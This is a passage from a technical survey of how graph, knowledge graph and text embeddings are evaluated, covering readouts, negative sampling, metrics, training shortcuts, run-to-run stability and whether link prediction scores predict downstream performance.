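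Jin and colleagues tie these ideas to three older definitions from sociology. Two nodes are structurally equivalent if they have exactly the same neighbours. They are automorphically equivalent if one could relabel the nodes so that the two swap places and the graph stays the same. They are regularly equivalent if they relate in the same way to equivalent nodes, so two managers can qualify even if their teams differ in size. Despite its name, structural equivalence is a form of proximity, because nodes with the same neighbours are at most two steps apart. On artificial graphs, the proximity methods node2vec and LINE were more than four times as accurate at predicting structural equivalence as GraphWave and xNetMF, two methods designed to capture roles.

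### Two stars

Suppose a graph consists of two separate stars, each with a hub linked to three leaves. Its eight nodes form 28 pairs, of which 6 are linked and 22 are not. Embedding P records only which star a node is in, with the vector (1, 0) for the first star and (0, 1) for the second. Embedding S records only a node's role, with (1, 0) for hubs and (0, 1) for leaves.

With a dot product as the readout, P gives a score of 1 to pairs in the same star and 0 to all other pairs. Each real link therefore scores higher than the 16 pairs that span the two stars and ties with the 6 pairs of leaves that share a star. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (16 + 3)/22 = 19/22, or about 0.86.

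S does far worse than guessing. A hub and a leaf have a dot product of 0, so every real link scores 0, while two hubs or two leaves score 1. Each link scores lower than 16 of the 22 unlinked pairs and ties with the other 6, which each consist of a hub and a leaf from the other star. The AUROC is therefore 3/22, or about 0.14.

The readout causes the low score. A bilinear readout scores a pair of vectors u and v as uᵀWv, where W is a learned matrix. If W has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, hub-leaf pairs score 1 and all others score 0. The links now score higher than the 16 pairs that previously outscored them, and the AUROC for S rises to 19/22, the same as for P.

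| Task | Readout | P (star) | S (role) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link prediction | Dot product | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Link prediction | Trained bilinear readout | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Classifying nodes by star | Linear classifier | 1 | 0.5 |
| Classifying nodes by role | Linear classifier | 0.5 | 1 |

All the figures are AUROCs. The last two rows are both node classification, but they rank S and P in opposite orders. S identifies roles perfectly but gives both hubs the same vector, so it cannot identify a node's star. P identifies the star perfectly but gives a hub the same vector as its leaves. A report that an embedding is "good at node classification" should therefore specify the labels. It should also specify the metric, because a classifier that calls every node a leaf would be 75 percent accurate at naming roles.

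The example simplifies real link prediction in one respect. Researchers normally hide some of the links before they train the embedding, then test whether the hidden links score higher than pairs of nodes with no link.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Feature Heterophily on Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, found the same problem with dot products in realistic models. A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's vector by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. They conclude that a dot product of these vectors is suitable only when linked nodes have more similar features than unlinked ones. When linked nodes had less similar features, DistMult, a dot product with a learned weight on each coordinate, did up to 55 percent better. Negative weights can give pairs of unlike nodes high scores. Two weights of −1 would be enough to raise S to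 19/22.

DistMult has limits too. Zhu and colleagues prove that no single linear readout can perfectly separate links from non-links when nodes link only if they are moderately similar, so that near-copies and complete opposites both stay unlinked. They recommend a small neural network instead. Many large systems still use dot products because software can quickly find the highest one among millions of vectors.

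### What link prediction training does to the vectors

P and S are artificial, since no one trained them. Training for link prediction with a dot product produces a recognisable geometry, and *MOCHI* (Mattos and Silva, 2026) describes three features of it. A vector's length is roughly the square root of the node's degree, because a node with many neighbours needs a large dot product with each of them. Neighbours' vectors point in similar directions for the same reason. If linked nodes also tend to share properties, the vectors crowd into a cone on one side of the origin. The square-root rule comes from methods that factorise a matrix of links, so it may hold only loosely for other methods.

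The two stars obey the rule exactly. The two-coordinate vectors whose dot products come closest to the graph's table of links (1 for a link, 0 otherwise) are, up to a rotation:

- (0.93, 0) for the first hub and (0.54, 0) for its leaves
- (0, 0.93) for the second hub and (0, 0.54) for its leaves

A hub has three times the degree of a leaf, and its vector is √3 times as long. The dot product is 0.50 for linked nodes, 0.29 for two leaves in the same star and 0 for nodes in different stars, so the AUROC for link prediction is 1. A linear probe also predicts both kinds of label perfectly. Whichever coordinate is larger identifies the star, and a cut-off of 0.73 on the sum of the coordinates separates hubs from leaves.

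A prototype classifier fails on the same vectors. It averages the labelled examples of each class into a prototype and assigns a new node to the class whose prototype has the highest dot product with the node's vector. Many graph foundation models, which aim to handle new graphs and tasks with few labels, use this method because it needs no training. Here the prototypes are (0.47, 0.47) for hubs and (0.27, 0.27) for leaves. Every node has a larger dot product with the hub prototype, so the classifier labels all eight nodes as hubs, which is correct for only two. The boundary between two prototypes always passes through the origin, and here all the vectors lie on one side of that boundary. A linear probe avoids this problem because it has an offset that can move the boundary.

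Mattos and Silva also point out that a class whose prototype lies between those of other classes can never be the sole top-scoring class. This can easily happen to a class that mixes hubs with peripheral nodes, because its average resembles neither group. In a simulation with one such mixed class, the prototype classifier eventually classified none of its members correctly, while a linear readout with an offset still classified 80 to 85 percent correctly. In the embeddings of AnyGraph, a foundation model, several class prototypes lay well inside the region spanned by the others on all three graphs that Mattos and Silva examined.

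The other weakness is that a node's number of links can affect the confidence of its classification. Take two nodes with degrees 1 and 16 whose vectors point in the same direction, with lengths 1 and 4. If the first node's scores for two classes differ by 1, the usual conversion into probabilities gives a confidence of 73 percent. The second node's scores then differ by 4, which gives 98 percent, although the nodes differ only in their number of links. Scaling all vectors to the same length would solve this but would also remove the information about degree, which distinguishes hubs from leaves in the example.

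Fitting a better linear readout to AnyGraph's frozen embeddings recovered part of the lost accuracy. Mattos and Silva's model, trained directly on small classification and link prediction problems, still matched or beat the better version of AnyGraph on three of five node classification datasets. AnyGraph kept a slight lead in link prediction, the task it was trained for.

### Rankings from 2019 to 2026

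Large comparisons of embedding methods have repeatedly found no overall winner. Gurukar, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *Network Representation Learning*, tested 12 methods on 15 datasets. M-NMF, which is designed to preserve communities, was the most competitive at link prediction, and NetMF, which factorises a matrix derived from random walks, was the most competitive at node classification. A hand-made set of simple graph statistics predicted links about as well as the embeddings on many datasets.

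Some of the differences between published results came from how the classifier was tuned rather than from the embeddings. On a network of bloggers, an old method called Laplacian Eigenmaps had an F1 score of 3.9 percent, close to what earlier papers had reported for it. When Gurukar and colleagues tuned the settings of the logistic regression that classifies nodes from their vectors, the score rose to 29.2 percent. Tuning the classifier for a new method but not for the old ones can therefore make the new method appear to be an advance.

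In 2021, Jin and colleagues compared 11 methods on 35 real and synthetic datasets, focusing on structural roles. They left out link prediction because they considered it a task for proximity methods. They classified nodes with three readouts (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and nearest neighbours), and a method's rank often changed considerably with the readout. GraphWave, for example, ranked higher with the support vector machine than with logistic regression. Rankings also differed between F1 and AUROC.

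The definition of the labels also affected which methods ranked highest. A standard test uses networks of airports joined by flights, with each airport labelled by how busy it is. The original labels divide the airports into four groups of equal size. Jin and colleagues instead divided them on a logarithmic scale, which gives a few very busy airports and many quiet ones. Two methods that had ranked in the middle, MultiLENS and RiWalk, then performed best. Both labelings are reasonable, but neither corresponds to independently identified roles. The original labels also largely follow degree, the number of connections an airport has, so a high score on them may show only that the vectors encode degree.

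The proximity methods node2vec and LINE generally ranked low on these role-based labels, as expected. But some of the best performers were plain histograms that count how many of a node's neighbours have each degree, so a new role-based embedding should at least beat those.

The pattern still held in *Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction* (2026), in which Jankowski, Kitsak and Celińska-Kopczyńska compared 13 methods that place nodes in hyperbolic space. The available room in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits networks with a few hubs and many peripheral nodes. For link prediction, they hid 10 or 50 percent of the links and ranked candidate pairs by distance. For topology reconstruction, they used the coordinates to generate new networks and compared these with the original on properties such as degree distribution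 and the number of triangles.

On synthetic networks, methods that did well at link prediction generally also did well at reconstruction. However, KVK came first in link prediction and about sixth in reconstruction, while Mercator came first in reconstruction and about fifth in link prediction. Mercator's generated networks had the right overall statistics but often linked different pairs of nodes from the original. This is a serious defect when looking for missing links, though it is harmless when the goal is a realistic artificial network.

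KVK lost its lead on 11 real networks, where the top four methods for link prediction included one that uses no embedding and simply counts the neighbours two nodes share. The synthetic networks were generated from the same hyperbolic model that methods like KVK assume, so the results on them probably overstate how well such methods perform. Jankowski and colleagues suggest that KVK's restriction on degree distributions may also have hurt it on the real networks. They did not test node classification.

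### Which pairs count as negatives

A link prediction test compares real links with negatives, which are pairs of nodes without a link. Most graphs have far too many negatives to use them all, so evaluators take a sample. The choice of sample can determine which method performs best, as the two stars show. The last column below uses only the product of the two nodes' degrees as the score.

| Negatives in the test | P, dot product | S, bilinear readout | Product of degrees |
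|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 unlinked pairs | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Hub and leaf from different stars | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two leaves from the same star | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

P and S score equally when the negatives include all unlinked pairs. P scores higher if every negative pairs a hub with a leaf, as the real links do, and S scores higher if every negative is a pair of leaves that share a hub.

The product of degrees does well in the first row because links involve hubs more often than random pairs do. In the example, hubs make up a quarter of the nodes but half of all link ends. Real evaluations have the same bias. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity indices* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 90 graphs in which a score based only on degree had an average AUROC of 0.83 and ranked 13th of 26 methods. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark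 Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) found that, on a crawl of dark web pages, the AUROC of a degree-only score fell from 0.976 with random negatives to 0.665 with a partial correction for degree and 0.550 with negatives that closely matched the degrees of the real links.

Matching the degrees is the right way to test whether an embedding has learned anything beyond popularity. It is less suitable for predicting how well a deployed system will work, because popular accounts gain more followers and a recommender may legitimately use that.

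*Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) describes a scheme for choosing which links to hide. It picks a link with probability proportional to (k₁k₂)^β, where k₁ and k₂ are the degrees of its two ends. With β = 0, all links are equally likely to be picked, and a positive β favours links between hubs. The paper cites earlier evidence that different ways of hiding links produce different rankings of algorithms, and concludes that how links are sampled affects the difficulty of the prediction problem.

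### Which metric

AUROC weights every comparison between a link and a non-link equally, but many users look only at the highest-ranked pairs. Suppose a network of 1,000 people has 100 hidden links and about 500,000 pairs with no link. If a method has an AUROC of 0.99, the average hidden link scores below about 5,000 of the unlinked pairs, so the method's top 100 suggestions might contain no real links. Another method might rank 50 of the hidden links first and scatter the other 50 at random. Its AUROC would be only about 0.75, but its first 50 suggestions would all be correct.

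Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, measured how often such disagreements arise across 25 algorithms, 340 real networks and 12 metrics. Seven of the metrics, including precision, recall and F1, need a cut-off. Bi and colleagues prove that these seven always rank algorithms identically at the same cut-off, but the ranking depends heavily on where the cut-off is. Among the metrics without a cut-off, three that emphasise the top of the list gave very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.936. AUROC agreed with those three only moderately.

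Researchers disagree about whether to keep AUROC. Bi and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside one of the three top-heavy metrics, since it adds information they lack. *Rethinking Link Prediction for Directed Graphs* (2025) found that AUROC and average precision barely separated the methods it tested, and recommends metrics based on the rank of the correct links. Both recommendations are for benchmarks that aren't designed for a particular user. If a website shows each customer eight products, the share of correct suggestions among the first eight is a better guide than any of these metrics.

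### A possible shortcut in training

A model can also score well on link prediction by learning something about the training procedure. Maguire and Dasmahapatra (2026), in *Mini-Batch Class Composition Bias in Link Prediction*, noticed this when they gave trained models a batch of only real links. Most of the models rejected about half of the links, even though they had done well on the usual test.

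Models train on small batches of node pairs, and by convention about half the pairs in each batch are real links. Many link predictors use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from each internal value and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. The model can therefore learn to judge whether a pair looks more like a link than the other pairs in its batch, and so label about half of every batch as links. If a batch contains only links, such a model will misclassify about half of them.

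As a remedy, Maguire and Dasmahapatra randomly varied the share of real links from batch to batch. They tested six models on up to eight graphs and measured link prediction with hits@100, the percentage of hidden links that score higher than the 100th-best non-link. Hits@100 fell on average, in some cases dramatically. On the Computers graph, the model BUDDY dropped from 56.1 to 42.5.

At the same time, the internal vectors came to reflect the nodes' classes much better, although no model had seen a class label. The trace ratio, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them, rose from 0.013 to 0.238 for BUDDY on the citation network Pubmed. Maguire and Dasmahapatra also clustered the nodes, and the match between clusters and true classes improved in 35 of 36 comparisons.

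With the changed batches, link prediction on one graph, CS, improved for all six models, and so did the match with the classes. On most of the other graphs, someone who only wants to predict links would do better with the original training.

The evidence that batch normalisation causes the problem is mixed. When Maguire and Dasmahapatra removed it from two of the models, varying the batches no longer had much effect on the trace ratio, which supports their explanation. But the ratio stayed low, at 0.035 for BUDDY on the citation network Cora, compared with 0.059 for the original model and 0.140 for the corrected one. If the shortcut were all that kept these models from learning about classes, removing the layer that makes it possible should have raised the ratio. The varied batches may therefore also help in some other way.

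### Stable vectors and stable predictions

Most embedding methods involve chance, for example in their starting values or random walks, so two runs on the same graph give different vectors. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability between runs. Representational stability is the similarity of the vectors, and functional stability is the similarity of the predictions that a readout makes from them.

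Many node vectors can change between runs without changing any predictions, as long as each node stays on the same side of the classifier's boundary. But if most nodes lie close to the boundary, tiny movements can change many predictions. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many predictions change. Two runs that are each 90 percent accurate may make identical mistakes, or they may misclassify entirely different nodes and so disagree on 20 percent of all nodes.

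Schumacher and colleagues used five methods to train more than 150,000 embeddings with 4 to 4,096 coordinates. Accuracy usually rose with the number of coordinates and then levelled off, though for GraphSAGE and VERSE it often fell again at high dimensions. Node2vec and ASNE embeddings generally became more stable as coordinates were added, while GraphSAGE and VERSE embeddings often became less stable beyond some point. The number of coordinates that gave the most stable embeddings did not necessarily give the most accurate ones.

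Of the measures Schumacher and colleagues used, disagreement between predictions was the best guide to accuracy, partly because more accurate runs have less room to disagree. Two runs with error rates e₁ and e₂ must disagree on at least |e₁ − e₂| of the cases and can disagree on at most min(e₁ + e₂, 1). When Schumacher and colleagues rescaled disagreement to this range, most of the consistent trends disappeared.

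The results also differed between tasks. DGI and VERSE often did best at link prediction with fairly few coordinates. ASNE worked for node classification, but its link prediction accuracy was no better than always answering "linked". The choice of graphs may also explain this, because ASNE is designed to use information about each node in addition to the links, and the two link prediction graphs, unlike the five classification graphs, had no such information. Testing both tasks on the same graphs would separate the two explanations.

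### When the tasks agree

The same embedding is most likely to be best for both node classification and link prediction when neighbours tend to share a label, a property called homophily. If nodes in the two-star example are labelled by star, every link joins two nodes with the same label, and P is at least as good as S on both tasks. If they are labelled by role, every link joins two nodes with different labels, and the better embedding for classification is the worse one for link prediction with a dot product.

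Node classification and link prediction can require different information even when a graph has homophily. Suppose a community has 101 people, each with 10 friends within it, so that 90 percent of the pairs are not friends. A vector that records only each person's community can classify everyone by community perfectly, but it can't help predict which members of that community are friends.

*Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (2026) tested whether vectors learned for node classification help with link prediction on the same graph, and vice versa. Transfer from link prediction to node classification was far less reliable than the reverse and sometimes made classification worse. It did help when links were easy to predict from the graph's structure and classification still had room to improve.

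Training on both tasks together may be safer than training on one and reusing the vectors for the other. In *To Learn is to Wander* (2026), a model trained jointly on several graph tasks found 43.39 percent of the hidden links within its top 20 suggestions, compared with 40.37 percent for a version trained only on link prediction. Both had the same number of link prediction training steps, so the joint model had more training overall. Its node classification accuracy differed by only about half a point from that of a model trained only on classification.

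Link prediction embeddings are more likely to suit classification when a high share of links join nodes with the same label, so it is worth checking that share before reusing them. They can still work when the share is low. In the two stars, the vectors that predicted links perfectly also allowed a linear probe to identify every node's role. Maguire and Dasmahapatra likewise cite earlier work in which GNNs classified nodes well despite low homophily, provided that nodes of the same class had similar kinds of neighbours.

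## Link prediction and entity prediction in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Austin, capitalOf, Texas). Subjects and objects are entities, the nodes of the graph, and each relation is a different kind of link. Link prediction here means completing a triple, for example by answering (Austin, capitalOf, ?). Researchers usually train and compare knowledge graph embeddings on this task, but many users want the entity vectors for something else, such as predicting a person's profession or a city's population. The embeddings that complete triples best are often not the best at predicting such properties.

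### Scoring and ranking triples

The embedding model TransE treats a relation as a step from the subject to the object. If e_s and e_o are the vectors of the two entities and r is the vector of the relation, the score of a triple is

score(s, r, o) = −‖e_s + r − e_o‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. If Austin is at (1, 2), capitalOf is the step (2, 0) and Texas is at (3, 2), the triple scores 0, which is the highest possible score. Replacing Texas with an entity at (3, 5) gives −3.

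DistMult scores a triple with a dot product weighted by the relation's vector, so swapping the subject and object doesn't change the score. ComplEx avoids this by using complex numbers, and RotatE treats each relation as a rotation. Training is similar for all of these models. It makes false triples by substituting other entities into a known one, then adjusts the vectors until the known triple scores higher than the false ones.

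The standard test is entity ranking. To test a model on the triple (Austin, locatedIn, Texas), which was kept out of training, the evaluator scores every entity in the graph as a possible object, removes other answers known to be correct (such as the USA), and records the rank of Texas. The evaluator then does the same for the subject. The usual summary is the mean reciprocal rank. *Global and local evaluation of link prediction tasks with neural embeddings* (2018) points out that this average does not show how well a model predicts any particular relation. Two models could get the same score even if one is excellent at birthplaces and poor at employers and the other is the reverse.

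### The same ranking from different arrangements

Many different arrangements of the entities can rank the correct object first. Suppose a graph contains only three facts: Oslo is the capital of Norway, Berlin of Germany and Rome of Italy. A one-dimensional TransE model could place Norway, Germany and Italy at 0, 10 and 20, place each capital one unit higher, and represent capitalOf as a translation of −1. Every true triple then scores 0 and every false one scores less, so the mean reciprocal rank is 1. A linear regression on the capitals' positions can also estimate their latitudes (60, 52.5 and 42 degrees) to within one degree.

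If Norway and Oslo trade places with Germany and Berlin, the mean reciprocal rank is still 1, but the regression does much worse because the latitudes no longer fall steadily from one end of the line to the other. Its relative squared error (its squared error divided by that of always guessing the average) rises from 0.01 to 0.66. The three facts contain nothing about latitude, so training could just as easily produce either arrangement.

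Real graphs constrain the vectors more than this. If a graph also records which countries share a border, neighbouring countries are more likely to end up with similar vectors, which makes latitude easier to predict. Real embeddings also have hundreds of coordinates, and a trained readout can often find a useful combination of them. Embeddings trained for link prediction are therefore more useful for predicting a property when the recorded relations are closely connected to it.

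### Four models on 35 tasks

In the most direct test so far, *Beyond Link Prediction*, Ruffinelli and Gemulla (2024) trained TransE, DistMult, RotatE and ComplEx on link prediction, trying 30 settings for each. They then used the entity vectors, without further training, as the only input for 35 downstream tasks. Twelve were classification tasks, such as predicting a person's profession, and 23 were regression tasks, such as predicting a birth year or a film's rating. For each task they chose the readout from several candidates, including small neural networks and logistic or linear regression.

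The table shows the averages for two of the graphs. FB15K-237, a sample of Freebase, has about 14,500 entities, and YAGO3-10 has about 123,000. Link prediction scores are mean reciprocal ranks, classification scores are F1 averaged over classes and weighted by class size, and regression scores are relative squared errors, for which lower is better.

| Graph | Model | Link prediction | Classification | Regression error |
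|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | ComplEx | 0.346 | 0.844 | 0.447 |
| FB15K-237 | DistMult | 0.342 | 0.873 | 0.551 |
| FB15K-237 | TransE | 0.330 | 0.873 | 0.742 |
| FB15K-237 | RotatE | 0.312 | 0.868 | 0.797 |
| YAGO3-10 | ComplEx | 0.550 | 0.712 | 0.589 |
| YAGO3-10 | DistMult | 0.539 | 0.734 | 0.519 |
| YAGO3-10 | TransE | 0.504 | 0.742 | 0.447 |
| YAGO3-10 | RotatE | 0.436 | 0.701 | 0.696 |

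On FB15K-237, the four models rank in the same order on link prediction and regression. ComplEx is best at both but worst at classification, so the ranking depends on the downstream task. Someone who chose an embedding by its classification score would get a poor one for regression.

However, the classification result is fragile because one of the four tasks it averages, predicting a writer's type, has only 34 test entities. ComplEx scored 0.661 on this task and TransE scored 0.806, a gap that a few entities could produce. Without this task, ComplEx would have the highest average of the four models (0.905, against 0.902 for DistMult, 0.897 for RotatE and 0.896 for TransE). Regression on FB15K-237 is also noisy. The error for TransE and RotatE had a standard deviation of almost 0.29 over three runs of the readout.

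The results on YAGO3-10 are stronger evidence against relying on link prediction. TransE came third at link prediction but first at classification and regression. It had lower regression error than ComplEx on all five regression tasks and higher F1 on six of the eight classification tasks. On a third graph, Wikidata5M (4.8 million entities), ComplEx and TransE both scored 0.288 at link prediction, but TransE again had the lower regression error (0.596 against 0.687). Link prediction scores did correctly indicate that RotatE was a weak choice for regression on both smaller graphs.

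Embeddings trained only to predict links were useful for other tasks. The best of the four outperformed KE-GCN, a graph neural network trained directly on each downstream task, at classification on both of the smaller graphs and at regression on FB15K-237. KE-GCN did better at regression on YAGO3-10.

### Training on more than links

Ruffinelli and Gemulla also asked whether the embeddings had captured other simple facts about the graph. They used five tasks, all scored by mean reciprocal rank:

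- Link prediction fills in a missing subject or object, as in (Austin, locatedIn, ?).
- Relation prediction fills in the relation between two entities, as in (Austin, ?, Texas).
- Domain prediction finds the entities that can be the subject or the object of a relation, such as everything that is located somewhere.
- Entity neighbourhood prediction finds the entities linked to Austin by any relation.
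- Relation neighbourhood prediction finds the relations that Austin takes part in.

On FB15K-237, standard ComplEx scored 0.805 at relation prediction and 0.423 at domain prediction, but only 0.016 and 0.046 on the two neighbourhood tasks. A model may therefore correctly predict which place Austin is the capital of and still fail to list capitalOf among Austin's relations.

These low scores may be due more to the readout than to the vectors. The last three tasks leave one slot of the triple open, and the standard models cannot represent an open slot. Ruffinelli and Gemulla tried every possible entry in that slot and kept the highest score, so one false triple with an unusually high score can make the answer wrong. A trained readout might recover much more information from the same vectors.

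Their remedy, multi-task training, trains a model on all five tasks together and adds vectors that stand for "any subject", "any relation" and "any object". ComplEx's score for relation neighbourhoods rose from 0.046 to 0.794, while link prediction fell only from 0.346 to 0.336. Since the added vectors also change the readout, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better entity vectors.

The downstream tasks avoid this problem because they use only the entity vectors. Multi-task training improved both classification and regression for ComplEx and RotatE on the two smaller graphs. It worsened both for TransE on FB15K-237, and it increased the regression error of both models tested on Wikidata5M. It helped more consistently when classification labels were scarce, except with TransE.

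On FB15K-237, leaving link prediction out of multi-task training gave better downstream results than both standard training and full multi-task training in half of the cases. Leaving out other tasks often helped too, so this doesn't mean that link prediction is especially harmful. TransE's regression error was 0.681 with all five tasks, 0.486 without link prediction, and 0.458 without relation neighbourhoods.

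A version of ComplEx trained without link prediction or relation prediction scored only 0.001 on link prediction, but its classification score was 0.849, about the same as the standard version's 0.844. Its regression error was higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.447. At least with these models and this graph, an embedding can support good entity classification with almost no ability to predict links.

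### Embeddings designed for downstream use

Lefebvre and Varoquaux (2025), in *Scalable Feature Learning on Huge Knowledge Graphs for Downstream Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. If an embedding fits the real triples closely, applying a relation to an entity's vector gives roughly the vector of the right answer, so a readout can recover the property easily. Ordinary training also lowers the scores of false triples, which helps separate right answers from wrong ones but can make the embedding fit the real triples less closely.

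Their method, SEPAL, uses false triples for only a small part of the graph:

1. It selects a core of well-connected entities.
2. It trains an ordinary model, such as DistMult, on the core to obtain vectors for the core entities and the relations.
3. It keeps those vectors fixed and computes the rest from them. Each remaining entity repeatedly adds up what its neighbours and relations imply about its position (with TransE, this is the neighbour's vector plus the relation's step), and the method then rescales the result to length 1.

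The third step uses only real triples. Without false triples to keep them apart, the vectors could all converge on the same point, but the fixed core prevents this.

Lefebvre and Varoquaux tested SEPAL on seven graphs with up to 91 million entities and on 46 downstream tables, for tasks such as predicting house prices or the language of a philosopher. On four tables of real-world data, SEPAL had the best average results whichever graph supplied the embeddings. In link prediction, its average mean reciprocal rank was lower than PyTorch-BigGraph's (0.541 against 0.617), but the differences between the methods that could handle all seven graphs were not statistically significant.

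The results for FastRP also fit their explanation. This much simpler method multiplies the matrix of links and its powers by a random matrix. It uses no false triples and ignores relation types, so it cannot distinguish a birthplace from a place of death. It still beat most of the dedicated knowledge graph methods on the downstream tables. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of false triples, because the methods differ in other ways too. Lefebvre and Varoquaux also tuned SEPAL for their tables but ran several other methods with their developers' recommended settings, which probably widened SEPAL's lead.

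A direct comparison of link prediction and downstream performance gave an R² of about 0.1, so link prediction accounted for about a tenth of the variation in downstream performance (a correlation of about 0.3). The figure comes from the four tables set aside for tuning, so it is a rough estimate that may not hold for the other 42.

In SEPAL, choosing the core by number of links worked better for the downstream tasks on tables, while making sure the core included every type of relation worked better for link prediction. An entity's properties may be predictable from its general surroundings, but completing a triple requires a good vector for the particular relation.

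### Mixed correlations

Earlier evidence from Kalinowski and An (2022), in *Repurposing Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Triple Representation via Weak Supervision*, is hard to interpret. They combined the vectors of a subject and an object, then trained another network on the result to predict the relation between them. They compared this task, which they call triple classification, with link prediction across six models and reported correlations of −0.64 on FB15K-237 and 0.43 on WN18RR, a graph of word meanings.

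The scores they publish for the six models do not reproduce these correlations. In those scores, the correlation between mean reciprocal rank and each model's best F1 is −0.53 on FB15K-237 and −0.70 on WN18RR, so even the sign of the reported WN18RR correlation is in doubt. The FB15K-237 figure depends heavily on RESCAL, which was best at link prediction but scored only 0.066 at triple classification. Without RESCAL, the correlation is +0.34. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none of these figures is.

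ReliK, a measure proposed by Egger, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *ReliK*, appears to support the opposite view, because it uses only an embedding's triple scores and still predicts performance on several tasks. For the triple (da Vinci, painted, Mona Lisa), it first ranks the triple's score against those of all false triples that begin with da Vinci, whatever their relation and object. It then ranks the score against those of all false triples that end with the Mona Lisa. The measure is the average of the two reciprocal ranks:

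ReliK = ½ (1/rank among triples with the same subject + 1/rank among triples with the same object)

If the triple comes second in one ranking and fourth in the other, ReliK is ½(1/2 + 1/4), or 0.375.

Egger and colleagues calculated the average ReliK for 100 random parts of a graph and compared it with performance on those parts, using up to eight models on each of four graphs. The correlation with relation prediction was at least 0.63 in 21 of 23 cases. It ranged from −0.40 to 0.90 for predicting the object of a triple, and from −0.24 to 0.69 for judging whether a triple is true. Some of the weak correlations may come from poor training, since the researchers used near-default settings and some models, such as ComplEx, had object prediction scores close to zero everywhere.

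These results are compatible with those of Ruffinelli and Gemulla because ReliK was tested on different parts of a graph with the same embedding. A high correlation therefore means that ReliK can be used to find where an embedding is reliable, but it doesn't show that ReliK can be used to choose the best of several embeddings. The three tasks also all concern triples, and a measure based on ranking triples should do better on those than on predicting a person's height.

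### Few models, tuning and selection

The small number of models seriously weakens the comparisons between embeddings. With four models there are only 24 possible rankings, so two unrelated tasks will produce the same ranking about 4 percent of the time, and moderate disagreement is common even between related tasks. The models in these studies also had similar link prediction scores. On FB15K-237, Ruffinelli and Gemulla's models all scored between 0.312 and 0.346. Correlations tend to be weak when one quantity barely varies, so adding some badly trained models would probably strengthen them.

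This cannot explain everything, since the version of ComplEx that scored 0.001 on link prediction was far outside that narrow range and still classified entities well. It also does not explain TransE's consistent lead over ComplEx in regression on YAGO3-10.

Another possible cause is that researchers choose each model's settings by link prediction performance, when other settings might work better downstream. Ruffinelli and Gemulla tested this on FB15K-237 by choosing settings for ComplEx and DistMult by downstream performance on validation data. Regression error fell by only about 0.01 for each model. ComplEx's classification score rose from 0.844 to 0.850, but DistMult's fell from 0.873 to 0.846, probably because of overfitting.

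Lefebvre and Varoquaux also found that tuning for link prediction can help on other tasks. GraSH, a system that searches for good link prediction settings, ran for about 33 hours on a DistMult model of Freebase. Its vectors beat those of three other large-scale systems on three of four downstream tables, though SEPAL did better than GraSH on all four. Link prediction may therefore be adequate for tuning a given type of model, even though it is a poor guide to choosing between types. The evidence for this is limited, and SEPAL's choice of core is a counterexample.

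### Different vectors from repeated training

Retraining a model can change its predictions substantially while barely changing its link prediction score. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) trained seven models five times each on up to three graphs, using different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. The standard deviation of the mean reciprocal rank was usually 0.003 or less. Yet two runs of RotatE shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers to a query on FB15K-237, and 2.3 on WN18RR.

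Both findings can hold because the mean reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the known right answer. If two runs each rank the right disease second among those a drug might treat, both score 0.5, even if they share no other suggestions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test the suggestions in a laboratory. For most combinations of model and graph, even the top answer differed between runs at least about 40 percent of the time. TransE was much more stable and kept nearly eight of its top ten answers.

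The entity vectors also differed between runs. Two runs of DistMult on FB15K-237 shared on average 5.6 of each entity's ten nearest neighbours. Rotating all the vectors leaves the neighbours the same, so the runs must have arranged the entities differently. Changing only the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the choice of false triples or even the type of graphics processor caused similar instability. A model's best settings were not consistently more stable than its middling ones.

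The results of Méroué and colleagues raise doubts about small differences between embeddings, although the team did not measure downstream accuracy, and a trained classifier may do equally well with two different arrangements. Ruffinelli and Gemulla repeated the readout's training three times but not the embedding's, so their standard deviations leave out variation between training runs of the embedding. For example, TransE scores 0.742 and DistMult 0.734 in classification on YAGO3-10, and another training run of either model might reverse their order. Repeating the downstream tests with several separately trained copies of each embedding would show which differences are real.

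## Text embedding tasks and the layers of a language model

Researchers mostly compare knowledge graph embeddings on a single task, link prediction. They usually compare text embeddings on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of many tasks with a public leaderboard that ranks models by their average score. The ranking depends on how much each task counts towards that average. Researchers have also used these tasks to compare the layers of a single language model, and they disagree about which layers are best.

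### How MTEB scores an embedding

Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, brought together 58 datasets in eight categories. One category, bitext mining, consists of matching sentences with their translations. The other seven make up the English benchmark:

| Category | Readout | Main score | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Logistic regression trained on labelled texts | Accuracy | 12 |
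| Clustering | k-means, with one cluster per label | V-measure | 11 |
| Pair classification | Cosine similarity of the two texts | Average precision | 3 |
| Reranking | Cosine similarity to the query, for a given list of texts | Mean average precision | 4 |
| Retrieval | Cosine similarity to the query, for a whole collection | nDCG@10 | 15 |
| Semantic similarity | Cosine similarity of the two sentences | Correlation with human ratings | 10 |
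| Summarisation | Cosine similarity to the closest human-written summary | Correlation with human ratings | 1 |

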